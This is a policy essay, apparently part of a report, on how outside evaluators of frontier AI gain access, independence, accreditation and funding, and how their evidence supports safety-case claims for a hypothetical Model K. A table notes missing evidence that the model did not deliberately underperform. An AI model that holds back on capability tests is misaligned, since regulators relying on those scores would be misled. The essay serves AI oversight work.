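A regulator reading the record also has to decide whether to believe the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, addresses this in AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations of AI. Adan and colleagues summarise its main conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model whatever they like, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

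SecureBio says it applies the standard by asking for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and by stating in its public report if its access was inadequate. Before publication, developers can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove bad results.

SecureBio also keeps some tasks completely private and compares the model's scores on them with its scores on the other tasks, to check whether those have leaked. It gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model for particular tasks. This makes reuse harder, because the developer has no task-by-task results to pass on, and a regulator would have to ask SecureBio for them.

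AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" access but does not define how much is sufficient for each kind of test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators receive | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs, with little information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
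| 2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to words, and substantial information | A significant rise in ability |
| 3 | Full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning, and comprehensive information | A very large rise in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe these levels match the Code's different standards for "appropriate" access, though the AI Office could read the Code differently. On this scale, the testers of Model K had roughly level 1 access, although they could also see its written reasoning. If Southland were worried about criminals who can fine-tune a model, it might ask for level 3.

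The time evaluators get varies just as much. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access lets evaluators fix and rerun a faulty test, but it takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

The standard is limited because evaluators wrote it. SecureBio helped develop it, and METR staff contributed. They know well what an evaluator needs, but a regulator may want someone else to check whether they meet their own conditions. Developers' views have a similar limitation. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says companies may use outside assessments, where appropriate, to confirm or supplement their internal work, which lets the company being tested decide whether to use them.

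Assessors can also work inside the developer for a time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a contract that covers access, security, independence and legal protection. It warns that a developer with too much control over the assessors' notes could undermine their independence, and suggests rotating assessors so they don't become too friendly with the company. The AI Office is interested in this approach and asked for experts' views in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It has also published a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

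### Accreditation

Accreditation bodies usually accredit testers under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The accreditation body visits the laboratory and examines whether its staff are competent and impartial, whether its methods work for their stated purpose, and whether it measures uncertainty properly.

Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several measure the same thing and compare results. The network's arithmetic pilot worked much like this. Singapore's first score for the model was more than six points below the American one, and the institutes traced the difference to faults in the test. If accredited AI evaluators had to run a shared benchmark every few months, they could catch similar faults before a regulator relied on their results.

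Under the ILAC arrangement, an AI testing laboratory would not need accreditation in every country. But the arrangement is between accreditation bodies, so a regulator would still need a basis in its own law to rely on the laboratory's tests.

This kind of accreditation does not yet seem to be established for tests of dangerous abilities in frontier models. Accreditation bodies would need assessors who understand these tests, and they are probably at least as scarce as evaluators. Test methods also change faster than a typical accreditation cycle. To allow for this, the bodies could accredit an evaluator for a type of work, such as "agent tests of hacking", and let it update the tasks under supervision.

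As with Good Laboratory Practice for chemicals, an accredited evaluator could still use a benchmark that tells a regulator little about real attacks.

Christoph suggests that the Commission endorse minimum conditions based on AEF-1 and define an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. This lighter route seems a sensible place to start, because full accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 might favour the few organisations that already have the resources for the paperwork, and the field badly needs new evaluators.

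### Few evaluators, and who pays them

The shortage makes independence harder to protect, because the same organisations work for several sides. METR works with developers on pilot risk assessments, partners with UK AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force. Each role is reasonable by itself, and regulators benefit from the expertise. But if the AI Office wanted a second opinion on a METR evaluation, it would have to find someone with similar skills who had not worked with METR, the developer or the Office.

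Government institutes may also depend on others. Adan and colleagues distinguish the ability to design an evaluation from control over the computers, data and model access it requires, and an institute may have only one of the two.

Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. METR receives model access and tokens (in effect, free use of the models) from companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other projects, and says it never accepts funding that depends on the findings. Illinois has a similar rule for its auditors' fees. These rules prevent the most obvious bias, but an evaluator may still worry that a developer won't invite it back after an embarrassing report.

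Charities have paid for much of the independent evaluation so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund paid for by the frontier companies, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator paid from the fund would depend less on any one developer but would still depend on the industry, particularly if the Forum, the companies' own association, chose who received the money. Alternatively, the companies could pay a compulsory levy, and a government or an independent board could choose the recipients. This would cost developers about the same but would need legislation.

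### Linking one body of evidence to several legal claims

Northland and Southland needed different arguments from the same record. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such arguments in safety cases, which set out why a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adapts the practice to AI with reusable templates. Each template has a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

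The claim can change while the evidence stays the same. For Model K, a developer might write three claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence in the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland: the model cannot solve most expert-level hacking tasks | Skilled testers tried to bring out the ability, and the model usually failed | 3 of 20 expert tasks; interval of 5% to 36% | A check that the model did not hold back |
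| Southland: the public product's safeguards withstand attack | The safeguards block nearly all harmful help, even when users try to get around them | 1 of 60 tasks with safeguards on | Jailbreaks and other languages |
| California: the developer did what its published framework promised | The framework's tests match the tests it carried out | Version, method, date and results | The framework and the published summary |

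Writing the arguments this way makes the gaps easier to see. Otherwise, the developer might offer the low score on expert tasks as general proof of safety, although it supports only Northland's claim. The first argument also resembles an existing template for "cyber inability", the claim that a model cannot give dangerous help with hacking.

Templates could also make regulators overconfident. The developer usually writes the safety case, and a well-organised argument can distract readers from a doubtful assumption. For Northland, that assumption is that success on 20 simulated tasks is a fair guide to real attacks. A template can require the developer to state the assumption, but someone with relevant experience still has to judge whether it is true. The proposal's case study concerned an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts, so it provides little evidence about how well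 the method would work for a frontier model under several laws.

The proposal includes three tools. A "builder" would help developers write and update the case, a "validator" would let governments or accredited outsiders check it, and a "registry" would store the checked versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes. The registry could be especially useful for reused evidence because authorities can struggle to find out which products depend on a faulty result, as they did with the flaw in Infineon's chips.

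Suppose someone discovers in March 2027 that the tool failures in the record were more common than the sample suggested, and that Model K might have solved half of the expert tasks with a working tool. With a good registry, Northland would learn that its claim had lost its main support and could reconsider the release. California could ask whether the developer's published summary needed correcting. Southland would not have to change its decision, because it never relied on the model being bad at hacking.
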